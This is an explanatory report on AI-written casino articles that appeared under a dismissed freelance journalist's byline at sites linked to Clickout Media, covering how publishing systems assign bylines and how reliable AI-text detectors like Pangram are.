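# The Clickout Media byline case: AI-written articles under a dismissed journalist's name

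## The journalist, the company and the July 2026 report

Ben Touati is a freelance journalist who wrote for Clickout Media, a search-marketing company, from January 2024 until March 2026. In July 2026 Press Gazette, a trade publication covering the British news industry, reported that AI-written articles had appeared under his name after the company dismissed him. Touati says he wrote none of them. Much of the report, *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026), is based on Touati's own account.

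A byline is the author's name printed on an article. Readers take it to mean that this person wrote the text and will answer for it, so what appears under a freelance journalist's name matters a lot for getting further commissions.

The other terms come from search marketing. Search engine optimisation, or SEO, is work that aims to make pages rank higher in search results. A site's standing with a search engine is called its site authority, and it comes largely from the site's age, reputation and links from other sites. In *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands* (Waugh, 2026), Vince Nero of the marketing firm BuzzStream explains that high-authority sites rank more easily, so marketers try to get their own articles published on them. When those articles cover an unrelated and profitable subject, typically casinos, the practice is called parasite SEO.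 The profit usually comes from affiliate deals, in which a casino or shop pays another business, the affiliate, for sending it customers. A well-established games site with a page of casino links can send many.

De-indexing means removing a page or a whole site from a search engine's results. Anyone who knows the address can still open the site, but a business that depends on search traffic loses nearly all its visitors. Waugh found that in March 2026 even a search for "Esports Insider" no longer returned a link to Esports Insider, one of the sites Touati had written for.

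### Clickout Media and Finixio

Clickout's website describes the company as "a PR and marketing agency specializing in Web3, finance, and tech" (Web3 is a loose name for online services that run on blockchains, the technology behind cryptocurrencies). Jobicy's *ClickOut Media*, a job-board profile and therefore a weak source, describes it as an affiliate marketing company founded in 2023, with headquarters in Naxxar, Malta, and a fully remote workforce. "Affiliate" is closer to what reporters have found the company doing, and the Malta headquarters fits Touati's impression that many of the managers lived there.

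The British end of the business is a registered company called Finixio Ltd, which is several years older than the Clickout brand. Waugh reports that Clickout trades as Finixio, and that the organisation still went by that name when Touati's contract began. The British company register at Companies House lists the two founders, Adam Grunwerg and Sam Miranda, as directors from 30 November 2018, and a finance chief joined them in May 2024. Finixio was buying news sites early on. Shome (2021), in *Finixio Acquires FX Media Outlet ForexCrunch.com*, described it as the operator of "a network of comparison brands" and reported its purchase of a currency-trading news site dating from 2009.

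It is unclear how much the founders still run the business. Several staff told Waugh that the two men no longer had much to do with it. The filing history in Companies House's *FINIXIO LTD* shows May 2025 updates to both men's entries as "persons with significant control", the legal label for people who own or direct a large share of a company. Both could be true, since owners can leave the daily work to managers.

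### Why nobody has a full list of its sites

In February, Waugh (2026) noted in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* that Clickout's name rarely appears on the sites it takes over. The people who sell to Clickout often do not name it either, and at least one did not know at the time that it was the buyer. That seller, who spoke to Press Gazette anonymously, said an individual with "little digital footprint" approached him in 2024 with an offer for his sports site. He thought it strange, but he was paid promptly and in full.

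Other sales were also announced without naming the buyer. When an Australian media group sold GamesHub, a video games site, in May 2025, its press release said only that the new owner was "not a digital media publisher". Aftermath's *The Secretive Company Filling Video Game Sites With Gambling And AI*, based on an eight-month investigation, later confirmed through several sources that the buyer was Clickout. The Escapist, a long-running games magazine that Touati would later write for, was sold to a "private investor" in June 2025. Insider Gaming and The A.V. Club's *The Escapist, other games sites hit with mass layoffs* identified that investor as Clickout in February 2026, when the company was cutting jobs there.

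A senior Clickout manager said in a talk that the company owns some sites and partners with others, and Aftermath found that even staff did not always know which were which. A writer who had a short trial at GamesHub said Clickout had encouraged her not to mention any connection between the company and the site. In internal messages that Aftermath obtained, an editor advised a colleague who had received a reporter's questions never to reply to anyone asking about any sites.

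The circulating estimate of up to 300 sites in the network comes from one former employee who spoke to Waugh. It may well be right, but if staff cannot always tell an owned site from a partner, it could easily include both. Reporters have confirmed far fewer sites individually. Besides GamesHub, Aftermath verified that Clickout owns Esports News UK, Esports.net and two Dutch gaming sites. Former employees told Aftermath only that the company was "linked" to The Escapist and Esports Insider.

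### Does Clickout own Esports Insider?

At some point between July and late October 2026, Clickout told Press Gazette that it does not own Esports Insider, the site where the 28 casino articles with Touati's name appeared. *AI articles appear under former writer's byline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports this denial. The website The Media Copilot used AI to draft this summary of Press Gazette's later reporting, and a human editor revised it. According to the summary, several employees told Press Gazette that Clickout ran the site, and material online connects Esports Insider with both Clickout and Finixio.

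The trade press had treated the purchase as fact long before. Fudge (2025), in *Esports Insider Sold to New Owner*, reported in January 2025 that the majority owner, Sport Global/SBC, had sold the site to an undisclosed buyer. That October, Yang (2025), in *ClickOut Media buys Gambling Insider for up to £14 million*, reported that Clickout had bought Esports Insider and a sister title, CasinoBeats, in summer 2024. The Esports Radar, an esports business news site, called Clickout the "parent company" of Esports Insider in March 2026 but dated the acquisition to 2025.

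The Esports Radar is an interested party. Sam Cooke, chief executive of the company that owns it, co-founded Esports Insider and was its managing director until he announced his departure along with the sale. He now competes with his old site, but few people were better placed to know who bought it. The disagreement over dates is a problem but not a decisive one, because a deal can close months before anyone announces it. A more serious problem is that neither Yang nor The Esports Radar cites a contract of sale.

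Touati's account also suggests that Clickout was involved with Esports Insider, despite its denial of ownership. He says that a Clickout manager moved him to the site and that Clickout cut off his access. When the work ended, he says, a manager gave the site's removal from Google as one of the reasons. A company with no stake in the site would probably not have been able to do all this. But a company can run a site that another firm legally owns, or operate one in partnership, so the denial could be accurate and still leave most of Clickout's role unexplained.

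Abu-Fadel reports that, according to Finixio's accounts, all its employees' jobs ended at the end of 2024. Yet Esports Insider still had full-time staff facing redundancy in March 2026, so presumably another company employed them. The published reports do not identify it. The evidence so far strongly suggests that Clickout controlled Esports Insider while Touati worked there, but there is no public proof of who legally owned it.

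### Touati's two years with the company

Touati, who was 48 when Press Gazette interviewed him, lives in Stockholm. He had taught German and English, worked in customer support and written marketing copy, some of it for online gambling firms. He told Waugh that the January 2024 contract was his way out of gambling copy and the start of a career he had wanted all his life.

Touati's first site was Techopedia, where he wrote about AI, cryptocurrency and general technology and could mostly choose his own subjects. Google penalised Techopedia in late 2024. The site recovered, Google penalised it again, and Clickout then abandoned it and let many of its staff go. Touati says he learned little of this at the time. He dealt with a manager through a group chat, and the manager told him that the site had a "keyword issue" and that the company had plenty of other assets and would place him with one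 of them.

The new place was Esports Insider, on the German side of the operation. Touati knew nothing about esports (organised competitive video gaming), but he knew games, and that was enough for the manager. In August 2025 the same manager told him that Clickout had acquired The Escapist and that it would suit him even better, which it did. He wrote about comic books, which he calls almost a lifelong dream, and got press passes to events. Throughout, he invoiced monthly, was paid through Deel, an online payment platform, and rarely spoke to anyone senior.

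In early 2026 managers told Touati that they had already let several freelancers go, partly because AI had made writers more productive. A manager later wrote that he would have to let Touati go too, because Google had de-indexed Esports Insider and The Escapist barely made money. Clickout revoked his access to its systems on 9 March, Touati says, and his work formally ended on 23 March.

Both dates come from Touati. They fit with what The Esports Radar reported that month from a different source. It reported that Google had placed a manual action (a penalty imposed by a human reviewer) on Esports Insider in early March, and that the site's owners had responded by letting staff writers and freelancers go. The two weeks between the dates matter in working out who wrote which articles because, by his account, Touati could not have published or edited anything on the site from 9 March, even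 though he still nominally worked for the company.

Accounts of his departure use different terms. Waugh's article uses "fired" in the headline, "made redundant" in the opening and "lost his job" later on. Touati says that from 23 March he "wasn't even employed". Strictly speaking, none of these terms suits a freelance. In Britain, redundancy is a form of dismissal for employees whose jobs have disappeared. When a client stops wanting a freelance's work, the contract ends.

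The mix-up over the words is understandable, though, because Esports Insider was losing salaried staff and freelances in the same weeks and for the same reason, and reporters wrote about them together. From Touati's side, the arrangement also looked a lot like a job. He thought of himself as working full-time as a journalist, and a manager moved him from site to site as the company's needs changed. Whether a court would call that employment depends on the contract and on which country's law applied. The applicable law is not obvious either, because Touati was in Sweden, his managers were apparently in Malta and the parent company's identity is uncertain.

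### How the story came out

Press Gazette had been writing about Clickout for months before it published Touati's story. Waugh's February article covered the dismissal of journalists at several games sites, and the March investigation described the wider business of buying sites and filling them with casino links. Touati found the first articles under his byline on 26 May. Press Gazette published his account on 9 July and updated it on 16 July, after the German Esports Insider site came back online with the 28 casino articles.

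Waugh quotes the headlines of several of the casino articles and gives their date range, so a reader in July 2026 could check that part of the account without relying on anyone's memory. Touati is the only source for what managers told him, so that part depends on his memory. Waugh does not name any of the managers.

Clickout has seldom answered reporters. Aftermath sent questions to seven of its editors and managers and received no reply, and Waugh had no reply in February. For the July story, the company said by email that it uses "AI-assisted content where appropriate" together with human checks and edits, and that it was working to make its AI agents more accurate. The passage Press Gazette quoted does not mention Touati or the use of his name.

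## How Touati's name came to stand on articles he did not write

A news website stores the text of each article in a database, along with a field that records the author. When a reader opens the page, the site shows the matching name as the byline. Anyone with enough access can fill in or change the author field, so they can put a person's name on an article, or move the name from one article to another, without that person doing anything.

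### What a publishing system stores

GamesHub ran on WordPress, the most widely used publishing software on the web. Waugh does not say what the German Esports Insider site ran on, but other systems store authors in much the same way. WordPress also has public documentation, so WordPress is a reasonable guide.

Each writer on a WordPress site has a user account with a login, an identification number and a public profile showing the writer's portrait, biography and list of articles. Each article has an author field containing the number of one account. According to the WordPress manual page for *wp_insert_post()*, the function that saves articles, this field defaults to the current user, but whoever saves the article can enter a different user's number. A byline may therefore show a name that somebody chose or one that the software filled in from the account in use.

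WordPress also keeps separate dates for an article's first publication and its latest change. The publication date is easy to alter, because the saving function accepts any date that a person or program supplies. Users normally cannot set the date of the latest change, because the software records the current time at each save. *Changeset 55080* (audrasjb, 2023) removed that date from the manual's list of settings because the function did not use it.

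An administrator can still change the last-updated date directly in the database, but this takes more effort than typing a date into a form, so it is usually better evidence than a publication date. However, each save overwrites the previous date. An article last updated on 15 May could have been new that day or on the site for years.

When a company takes away a writer's access, the writer's account remains, and the name stays in the list of authors that editors choose from. Keeping both makes sense because a departed writer's real articles still need their credit. Aftermath reports that in July 2025 a writer on a trial period at GamesHub had to ask an IT worker for a new password every day before she could log in. A company with that arrangement can lock a writer out without deleting the account, by not sending the next password.

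An administrator who does delete an account has to decide what happens to its articles. genkisan's request to WordPress's developers, *Pass $reassign in the delete_user hook*, gives the two options as "Delete all posts" and "Attribute all posts to" another user. WordPress's *wp_delete_user()* shows that the software represents this choice as one number, which identifies the account that will receive the articles. One menu selection can thus put a colleague's name on everything a departing writer published, without either of them knowing.

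### The five articles in May

Touati looked at the site on 26 May, about nine weeks after his work ended, and found articles under his name that he had not written. He told Waugh there were five. The site published them between 5:39 and a little after six in the morning, "day after day after day", until they stopped on 29 May. If there was one article a day, they ran from Monday 25 May to Friday 29 May.

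Touati based his conclusion that AI had written the articles partly on what he called "technical fingerprints", including strange tags. Such evidence varies a lot in quality. The publication times, which are close together but not identical, also suggest some automation, because a program that publishes each article as soon as it generates it would produce times like these. But the early hour doesn't establish that no person was involved, since editors often write an article in the afternoon and schedule it for the next morning.

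It also depends on which time zone the times are in, which Waugh does not say. WordPress stores each publication time twice, once in the site's own time zone and once in Greenwich Mean Time. In late May, Malta, Germany and Sweden are two hours ahead of GMT, so 5:39 GMT would be 7:39 in any of them. That is early for an editor to be at work, but not very strange.

On 2 June Touati filed a complaint with Clickout under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, over misuse of his personal information. Clickout took his name off the five articles, which reappeared under another writer's name and were still online under that name on 9 July. Clickout could evidently get a byline on the site changed, whatever its legal relationship to the site was. If Touati is right that AI wrote the articles, the new byline is also inaccurate. Waugh does not identify the second writer or say whether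 that person agreed to the change.

The opening of Waugh's article places these events "in the days after he left", but Touati's work ended on 23 March and the rest of the account dates the articles to late May. The later dates are probably right, because they come with times of day and lead directly to the complaint on 2 June, whereas the opening reads like a loose summary. The timing matters because leftover work, such as drafts already in a queue, could explain articles published within days of his departure, but is much less likely to explain articles published nine weeks later.

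It is also unclear which site carried the five articles. In Waugh's account, Touati looked at "the site", and the preceding passage mentions both Esports Insider and The Escapist. The German Esports Insider is the obvious candidate, but the articles were already live on 9 July, and according to the update of 16 July, that site appeared to have come back online only on 14 July. It may have gone down for a few days between those dates, or the articles may have been on The Escapist or somewhere else.

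### The 28 casino pages in July

When the German Esports Insider site returned, it had 28 articles under Touati's byline, all about casinos. One was about the best casinos that accept Google Pay, another was about credit cards, and a third reviewed places to play baccarat online. Their last-updated dates ran from 15 May to 14 July, the day the site apparently came back.

Waugh calls these "new articles", but some or all of them may be older casino guides that someone had updated. The dates show only when somebody last saved each page. The headlines include the year 2026, but search marketers routinely change the year in an old page's headline to make it look current.

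Touati was more careful on this point and left open the possibility that the text is older. "Whenever they were first written, every change happened while I was locked out," he told Waugh. His statement goes slightly further than the last-updated dates, which show only that the latest change to each page came after 9 March, when he lost access. If some of the pages existed before then, they could also have been changed before then, and the dates would no longer show it.

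Touati was firmer in Press Gazette's later report, from which Abu-Fadel quotes him as saying, "I never wrote or touched any of it, and couldn't have." His claim that he never wrote it rests on his word, and neither Waugh nor Abu-Fadel reports any evidence against it. The dates rule out his having made the updates, but they rule out his having written the original text only if it was written after 9 March.

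The July update describes the site's return as happening "in the wake of" Press Gazette's reporting, and the site did reappear five days after the article came out. But the earliest last-updated date is nearly eight weeks before the article and 11 days before Touati noticed anything wrong. If the dates are genuine, somebody was working on at least one of these pages well before any reporter had written about his byline, so the publicity cannot explain all the work on the pages, though it may have affected when the site came back.

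By 14 July, Clickout had known for six weeks that Touati objected to his name appearing on articles he had not written, and it had dealt with the five he complained about. Someone then saved at least one casino page on the day the site returned, and Touati's name was on that page when it became public again. If Clickout ran the site, as several employees told Press Gazette, it either had not looked for other pages with his name or had not removed his name from them.

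In a summary published on 27 October, Abu-Fadel gives the same number of pages and range of dates, but does not say whether the pages were still online by then or still under Touati's name.

### Bylines at GamesHub and the "ESI Editorial Team"

GamesHub also misattributed articles in several other ways. The Australian journalist Meghann O'Neill had written about the video game *Planet of Lana* for the site. A copy of the article from 18 March 2024 in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, shows her byline. Aftermath found that by December 2025 the same article credited a writer called Peter Morgan.

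According to his profile, Morgan started working for GamesHub in August 2025, yet his list of articles included pieces from years earlier. A former editor said the site had not commissioned anything from him in 2023 or 2024. Morgan did not respond to Aftermath's request for comment.

The site would look like this if an administrator had deleted O'Neill's account and attributed her articles to someone else. In August 2025 the chief operating officer of GamesHub's former owner told Aftermath that the new management had removed all current and former employees from the site at the former owner's insistence. If the new management did that by deleting accounts in WordPress, it would have had to choose between deleting the articles and attributing them to another user. Reattributing them would have taken away the writers' credit, although the request was presumably meant to protect them. This explanation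 does not require anyone to have intended to steal O'Neill's work, but it is a guess, because Aftermath does not make the connection and O'Neill may not have counted as an employee.

After the sale, the old GamesHub articles by Chris Button, an Australian technology journalist, kept his byline, but someone added closing sections to all of them that pointed readers to casino and betting guides. Almost all the site's older news articles gained similar links. Button emailed the new management to ask them to remove his profile and got no answer, though the "Meet the Team" page later stopped listing him.

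His case is closer to Touati's casino pages than O'Neill's is. If Touati's 28 pages had started out as articles he wrote, an update could have put new casino text under his name without any change to the author field. Touati says he never touched those pages, so this probably did not happen to him. But an accurate byline can become partly false when somebody else edits the article later.

The "Meet the Team" page was also misleading. After the former owner said that the new management had removed past employees, Clickout added more names to the page. At least four were freelancers who had written for GamesHub under its old owners but had produced nothing for it since the sale. A visitor would assume that they still worked there. One of them told Aftermath that for a freelancer "having a reputation for delivering honest and reliable work is everything", and objected to the gambling links in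 his older articles.

Writers at GamesHub could also freely change each other's work. On 29 July 2025 the headline of every story on the front page was changed to "this site is a scam". A freelancer who had grown suspicious of the management later took credit for the change in a video with two other new writers. The site was back to normal within about an hour, but until then every author on the front page had a headline that someone else had written. GamesHub apparently did not limit writers to editing their own articles, a restriction that sites can use to prevent such changes.

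Esports Insider also credited articles to an "ESI Editorial Team" instead of a named writer. According to Abu-Fadel, at least five of the site's writers appear to have lost jobs or freelance work, and these articles partly replaced theirs. Press Gazette ran articles with this byline through Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, and they scored 100% AI-generated, though such a score is not proof.

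The profile of the "ESI Editorial Team" is fairly close to an admission of this. It describes a newsroom that uses "automation, data tools, and emerging reporting technologies" for research, monitoring, verification and faster coverage. As Abu-Fadel reports it, the description does not mention writing, so a reader could think that people write the articles with help from software.

A house byline avoids attributing text to somebody who had nothing to do with it, but it leaves no identifiable person answerable for the article. If the "ESI Editorial Team" profile already existed in July, the site could have used it to fill the author field on a casino page instead of using a former freelancer's name. Abu-Fadel does not say when the profile first appeared.

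### A choice, a default or an old page

Somebody may have picked Touati's name on purpose. Some of Clickout's other sites used invented reporters, but Touati was a real person with two years of published work, so a reader who looked him up would find a genuine journalist. Several sources also told Aftermath that Clickout's sites had AI agents that could "emulate the style" of key personnel. None is reported to have imitated Touati, however, and a freelancer on the German side may not have counted as key. It would also have been reckless to choose his name again in July, after he had made a legal complaint about it.

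The name could also have been a default. A program that publishes articles has to log in through some account, and WordPress credits that account's owner unless instructed otherwise. If someone at Clickout had connected such a program to Touati's account, or had set up a template with his user number in the author field, the program would have kept crediting him until somebody noticed. This fits the May articles well, since they came out at about the same time each morning and stopped without any published explanation. It would mean that his account, or at least his number, was still in use after he could no longer log in.

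For the casino pages, it is at least as plausible that someone updated older material. Someone preparing the German site for its return could have gone through existing casino guides, changed the year and saved each one, which would produce 28 recent last-updated dates without any new articles. Touati's name might have got onto the guides earlier, when an administrator deleted another writer's account and attributed the articles to him. Esports Insider's job cuts in March may well have left accounts to clear out. It would have been careless to transfer a departing colleague's articles to a freelancer who was about to leave too, but that mistake is easy to imagine in a month when a site is losing most of its staff.

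The five May articles and the 28 casino pages may have different explanations. On the published evidence, the most likely explanation is a default for the articles and an update of older pages for the casino pages, but neither conclusion is secure. The first depends heavily on the times of day that Touati reported, and the second on a range of dates that would look much the same if all 28 pages were new. An accident is not a full excuse after 2 June, because the company knew by then that its sites could credit Touati with work that was not his, and a search for his name would have found the rest.

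Clickout's July statement that people check and edit its AI-assisted content does not help choose between these explanations. If an editor checked the five articles, they either did not look at the byline or saw it and let it through. If no editor checked them, the statement does not describe how these articles reached the site.

The writer on a trial period at GamesHub told Aftermath that she wrote each story, found the picture, wrote the headline and published it herself, and that nobody else looked at it first. That was a year earlier, on a different site, and a human wrote the articles, but it suggests that Clickout did not always require a check before publication.

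### Records that could settle it

Clickout, or whoever ran the German site, could probably answer most of these questions from its own records. WordPress numbers articles in the order it creates them, so the numbers of the 28 casino pages would show roughly how old they are, even if someone had changed their publication dates. By default, WordPress also keeps earlier versions of an article's title and text and records which account saved each one. Low numbers and several earlier versions would suggest that someone had updated existing pages, while high numbers and no earlier versions would support Waugh's description of the articles as new.

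The history of the byline is harder to recover, because WordPress's standard record of earlier versions leaves out changes to the author field. An investigator would need database backups or a separate log of administrators' actions. Login records would also help. If they showed that a program had used Touati's account in the early mornings of late May, the default explanation would be close to certain, whereas an editor's account saving the articles and entering Touati's number would mean that somebody had chosen to put his name on them.

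Clickout also recorded how much of an article came from AI. Aftermath saw screenshots of the company's work-management software, Monday, with labels ranging from "AI Minor" to "AI Significant". If the five May articles went through the same system, it may contain entries showing their labels and who ordered them.

Some of these records may no longer exist, since the German site went offline and came back. But GamesHub recovered quickly from the "scam" headlines, which suggests that at least one Clickout site kept earlier versions that its managers could restore within an hour.

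People outside the company have fewer ways to check. The most useful evidence would be archived copies of the casino pages from before 9 March, like the copy that revealed the change to O'Neill's article. The name on those copies would show whether the false credit began while Touati still worked there or whether his name later replaced someone else's. Waugh's article cites no archived copies of the 28 pages.

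## How to tell whether AI wrote an article

An archived copy of a casino page could show when Touati's name first appeared on it, but not whether AI wrote the text. Touati makes three claims that each need their own evidence: that AI wrote the articles, that he did not, and that somebody else put his name on them. A colleague could have written the five May articles without AI, and Touati would have just as much reason to object to his name on them. A writer can also generate an article with a chatbot and file it as his own, so proof that AI wrote a text does not show that the person named in the byline was uninvolved.

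### How detectors work

An AI-text detector analyzes only the wording of a passage, without checking it against a record of what chatbots have written.

Press Gazette used Pangram, a commercial detector. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), written by two of the company's staff, describes how they trained an early version. They started with about 28 million documents that people had written in 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common. For some of these, a language model wrote a "mirror", a new text with closely matching content. A neural network then learned to tell the human texts from the mirrors. The pairing matters because a network trained only on human restaurant reviews and AI-written essays might just learn to tell reviews from essays.

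To reduce false accusations, Emi and Spero next ran the partly trained network on more of the human documents and collected the ones it wrongly labelled as AI. They had language models write mirrors of those too, then retrained the network on the harder examples. According to a later model card (a developer's public description of a model), Pangram also adjusts the scores to make false accusations rarer, which means it misses somewhat more AI text.

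GPTZero, a rival detector, works differently. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, it measures how surprising a text's word choices are and how much that surprise varies across the text. Language models tend to choose predictable words, so an evenly predictable text looks AI-written. Emi and Spero criticise this approach because the Declaration of Independence also looks predictable to language models, which have seen it in training.

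Image checkers such as IdentifAI work in a similar way. Developers generally train a network on real photographs and AI-generated images, and the network estimates which group a new picture resembles. Waugh used IdentifAI on the portraits of two Clickout authors but reported the results without scores or error rates, so their reliability is hard to judge. Even a correct result applies only to the portrait, since a real writer may prefer a generated picture to a photograph.

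Press Gazette now has a stake in both tools. In September, after Touati's story, it launched Made by Humans, a product it devised that includes Pangram and IdentifAI (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). That is a good reason to look at tests by other people, though it doesn't make the earlier results wrong.

### What "100% AI-generated" means

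In June, Press Gazette reported that Pangram had flagged an article on one of Clickout's sports sites as "100% AI-generated". That percentage is not the probability that AI wrote the whole article.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) used Pangram to check papers submitted to one of its tracks and explained how the score is calculated. The software cuts a document into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. A window counts as AI if its probability is above 0.75, and the headline score is the percentage of windows that count as AI. A 900-word article might make three windows. If all three are above the cut-off, the score is 100%, even if a person wrote a few sentences in each. If a short news item fits into a single window, its score can only be 0% or 100%.

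The score also depends on the size of the windows, because shorter passages give the software less text to analyze. NeurIPS had ChatGPT write ten papers and ran them through Pangram at three window sizes. With the usual windows, all ten scored 100%. The average fell to 91% with windows of about 100 words and to 62% with windows of about 50 words.

Newer versions of Pangram also estimate how much AI contributed to a text. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) divides scores from 0 to 1 into four bands: human up to 0.25, lightly AI-assisted up to 0.5, moderately AI-assisted up to 0.75, and AI above that. When Pangram introduced the bands, the technology news site The Decoder reported that light assistance covers spelling corrections, grammar fixes and translations, while moderate assistance means that AI probably rewrote larger sections or added material.

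A score of "100%" means Pangram detected strong signs of AI throughout the article. This differs from the probability that a person wrote none of it, which takes the detector's error rates and an estimate of how common AI text is on the site to calculate.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can flag a human text as AI (a false positive) or miss an AI text (a false negative). Developers publish their own figures for both errors. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports that, on the company's benchmarks, Pangram 4 had a false positive rate of 0.0041% and caught 99.66% of AI texts.

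*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), from the University of Chicago, is the best-known outside comparison of AI detectors. It tested three commercial detectors and one free one on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including 300 news articles, and on counterparts to each passage written by four language models. Among the human-written news articles, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1% and Originality.ai 0.26%. The free detector, an older model called RoBERTa, wrongly flagged 78%, which makes it useless for accusing anyone of using AI.

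Later tests used newer models. Epoch AI compared 495 pre-2022 passages by 99 established writers with two sets of 297 passages from three models released in 2026. The models wrote one set from a short prompt and the other imitating the same writers' styles. Epoch AI counted a verdict of part human and part AI as a miss. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) used 200 human texts from a public benchmark and 200 new AI texts, some of them news articles. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) included Pangram 4.1 in a larger comparison of ways to identify AI text.

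*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages saved before 2022, when the web had hardly any AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested an older version on 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces from before December 2022.

Pangram's results in these tests were as follows.

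| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, news only | 0.08% | 0% to 0.33%, depending on the model |
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 from a short prompt, 30 of 297 in a writer's style |
| *Synthetic Sources* | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* | 0.00% | 3.3% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 2 of 20,100 | 29.2%, non-English only |
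| Russell and colleagues | 5 of 5,029 | Not measured |

Some of these figures overstate the detector's accuracy. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold separately for each genre, at whatever level worked best on their own texts, and a reporter checking one article can't do that. Small tests can also miss errors. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about three divided by the number of texts, which is 1.5% for 200 texts and 0.6% for 495.

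The web-page test is more convincing because it is large and uses ordinary pages, which are closer to what Clickout publishes than essays or novels are. Visokay and colleagues also ran a smaller, free Pangram model on the same kind of old pages, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that repeated page templates caused them. Anyone who reports a "Pangram" result should therefore name the model that produced it, which Waugh's February article doesn't do.

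The commercial version did less well in one test. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) examined abstracts of scientific papers from 2023 to 2025, and Pangram flagged about 15% of the originals. The paper acknowledges that some of those scientists may have used AI, so 15% is not a clean false positive rate. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the near-zero rates found on older human writing apply to everything people publish now.

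### German text and edited text

Touati's casino pages are in German, and researchers have tested detectors much less in German than in English. Emi and Spero reported accuracy of 99.44% on German product reviews and 99.95% on German Wikipedia articles in 2024, but gave no figure for German news. In the test by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of AI texts in a mixture of languages that included German. Those texts came from 2023 models, and the figure combines all the languages, so the rate for German could be much higher or lower.

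Machine translation can also make AI writing harder to detect. A company with English casino guides has an obvious reason to machine-translate them for a German site. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's model card lists AI translations as outside the detector's intended use. Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into 12 languages with GPT-4.1 and found that the AI scores fell by 13% on average. Translation was much more likely to hide AI use than to make human writing look like AI. A low score on a German casino page would therefore be weak evidence of human writing, while a high score would be stronger evidence of AI use.

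But the format of casino pages can also cause false positives. Masrour and colleagues warn that Pangram is more likely to misclassify lists and templated writing than ordinary prose, and a page that ranks online casinos is likely to contain plenty of both. They report a false positive rate of 0.03% on about 100,000 news articles in several languages, but that rate may not apply to such pages.

Clickout says that people check and edit its AI-assisted content, which can affect detection. *MixDetect* (2026), using a tool that scores each word, found that human editing lowers the measured amount of AI involvement in AI text. The drop may not be enough to change a detector's verdict. In the NeurIPS tests, Pangram still flagged AI-written passages after a person had made minor changes.

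Results conflict on whether Pangram flags human text that AI has lightly edited. NeurIPS had GPT-5.5 proofread and lightly copyedit ten human passages, and Pangram flagged none of them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that it flagged about 80% of lightly edited abstracts. Different cut-offs may explain part of the gap, since the test on abstracts counted scores of 0.4 to 0.6 as flags and NeurIPS required more than 0.75. The tests also used different types of writing and different instructions to the AI, and the NeurIPS sample of ten passages is very small.

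*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) helps explain why AI editing is harder to detect than AI writing. Software can measure the regular habits of style in a text written entirely by a model, but editing leaves less consistent signs. Some words become much more common after AI editing, such as "notably", which appeared 27 times as often as in human text. But many people use the word, so finding it in one article doesn't prove that AI was used.

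An "AI" verdict is more reliable evidence than a "mixed" one. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives for the "AI" label, but many more when it also counted "mixed" verdicts.

### What a flag is worth

People often misread false positive rates. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, from the romance book newsletter veryfineprint, takes Pangram's rate of one in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a one in 10,000 chance of being written by a human. The rate actually means that the detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-written texts. The share of flagged texts that are human-written also depends on how many of the texts checked were written by AI.

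Suppose a detector catches 98% of AI articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and an editor runs it on 1,000 articles. If 10% of them are AI-written, it flags 98 of the 100 AI articles and 9 of the 900 human ones, so 98 of its 107 flags, or 92%, are right. If only 1% are AI-written, the same detector, with the same error rates, flags about 10 AI articles and about 10 human ones, so only about half of its flags are right.

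With p for the share of articles that are AI-written, s for the share of those that the detector catches and f for the false positive rate, the chance that a flag is right is:

s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

A lower false positive rate makes a detector's flags much more reliable. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged 0.1% of human-written articles instead of 1%, about 91% of its flags would be right, even if only 1% of the articles were AI-written.

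In their newspaper audit, Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, about 17,000 articles in total. If the false positive rate was 0.1%, as they found on old opinion pieces, roughly 170 of those articles were wrongly flagged. Those errors hardly affect the overall estimate of 9%, but nobody could tell from the scores which articles were wrongly flagged.

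The audit carries a disclaimer that it does not assert who wrote any particular article. It also has a conflict of interest, because Emi and Spero of Pangram are among its authors. The audit did compare Pangram's results with GPTZero's on 1,000 articles. GPTZero agreed on 98.4% of the articles Pangram had labelled human, but only 78.4% of those Pangram had labelled AI. The audit attributes the gap to how the two detectors treat mixed text.

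Clickout says it uses AI-assisted content, so the share of AI articles on its sites is probably much higher than at an average newspaper, and a detector's flag there is more likely to be right. Several flags on the same site are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the errors may not be independent, and if a casino template triggers one false positive, it may well trigger 28.

### Other evidence, from strongest to weakest

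Internal records are the best evidence because they show how the article was made. NeurIPS relied on them when it moved from scores to judging individual papers. It rejected 178 outright and let researchers appeal on another 123 by producing a version history with copies from before and after they used AI. A publisher's editing history could provide the same kind of evidence for a news article.

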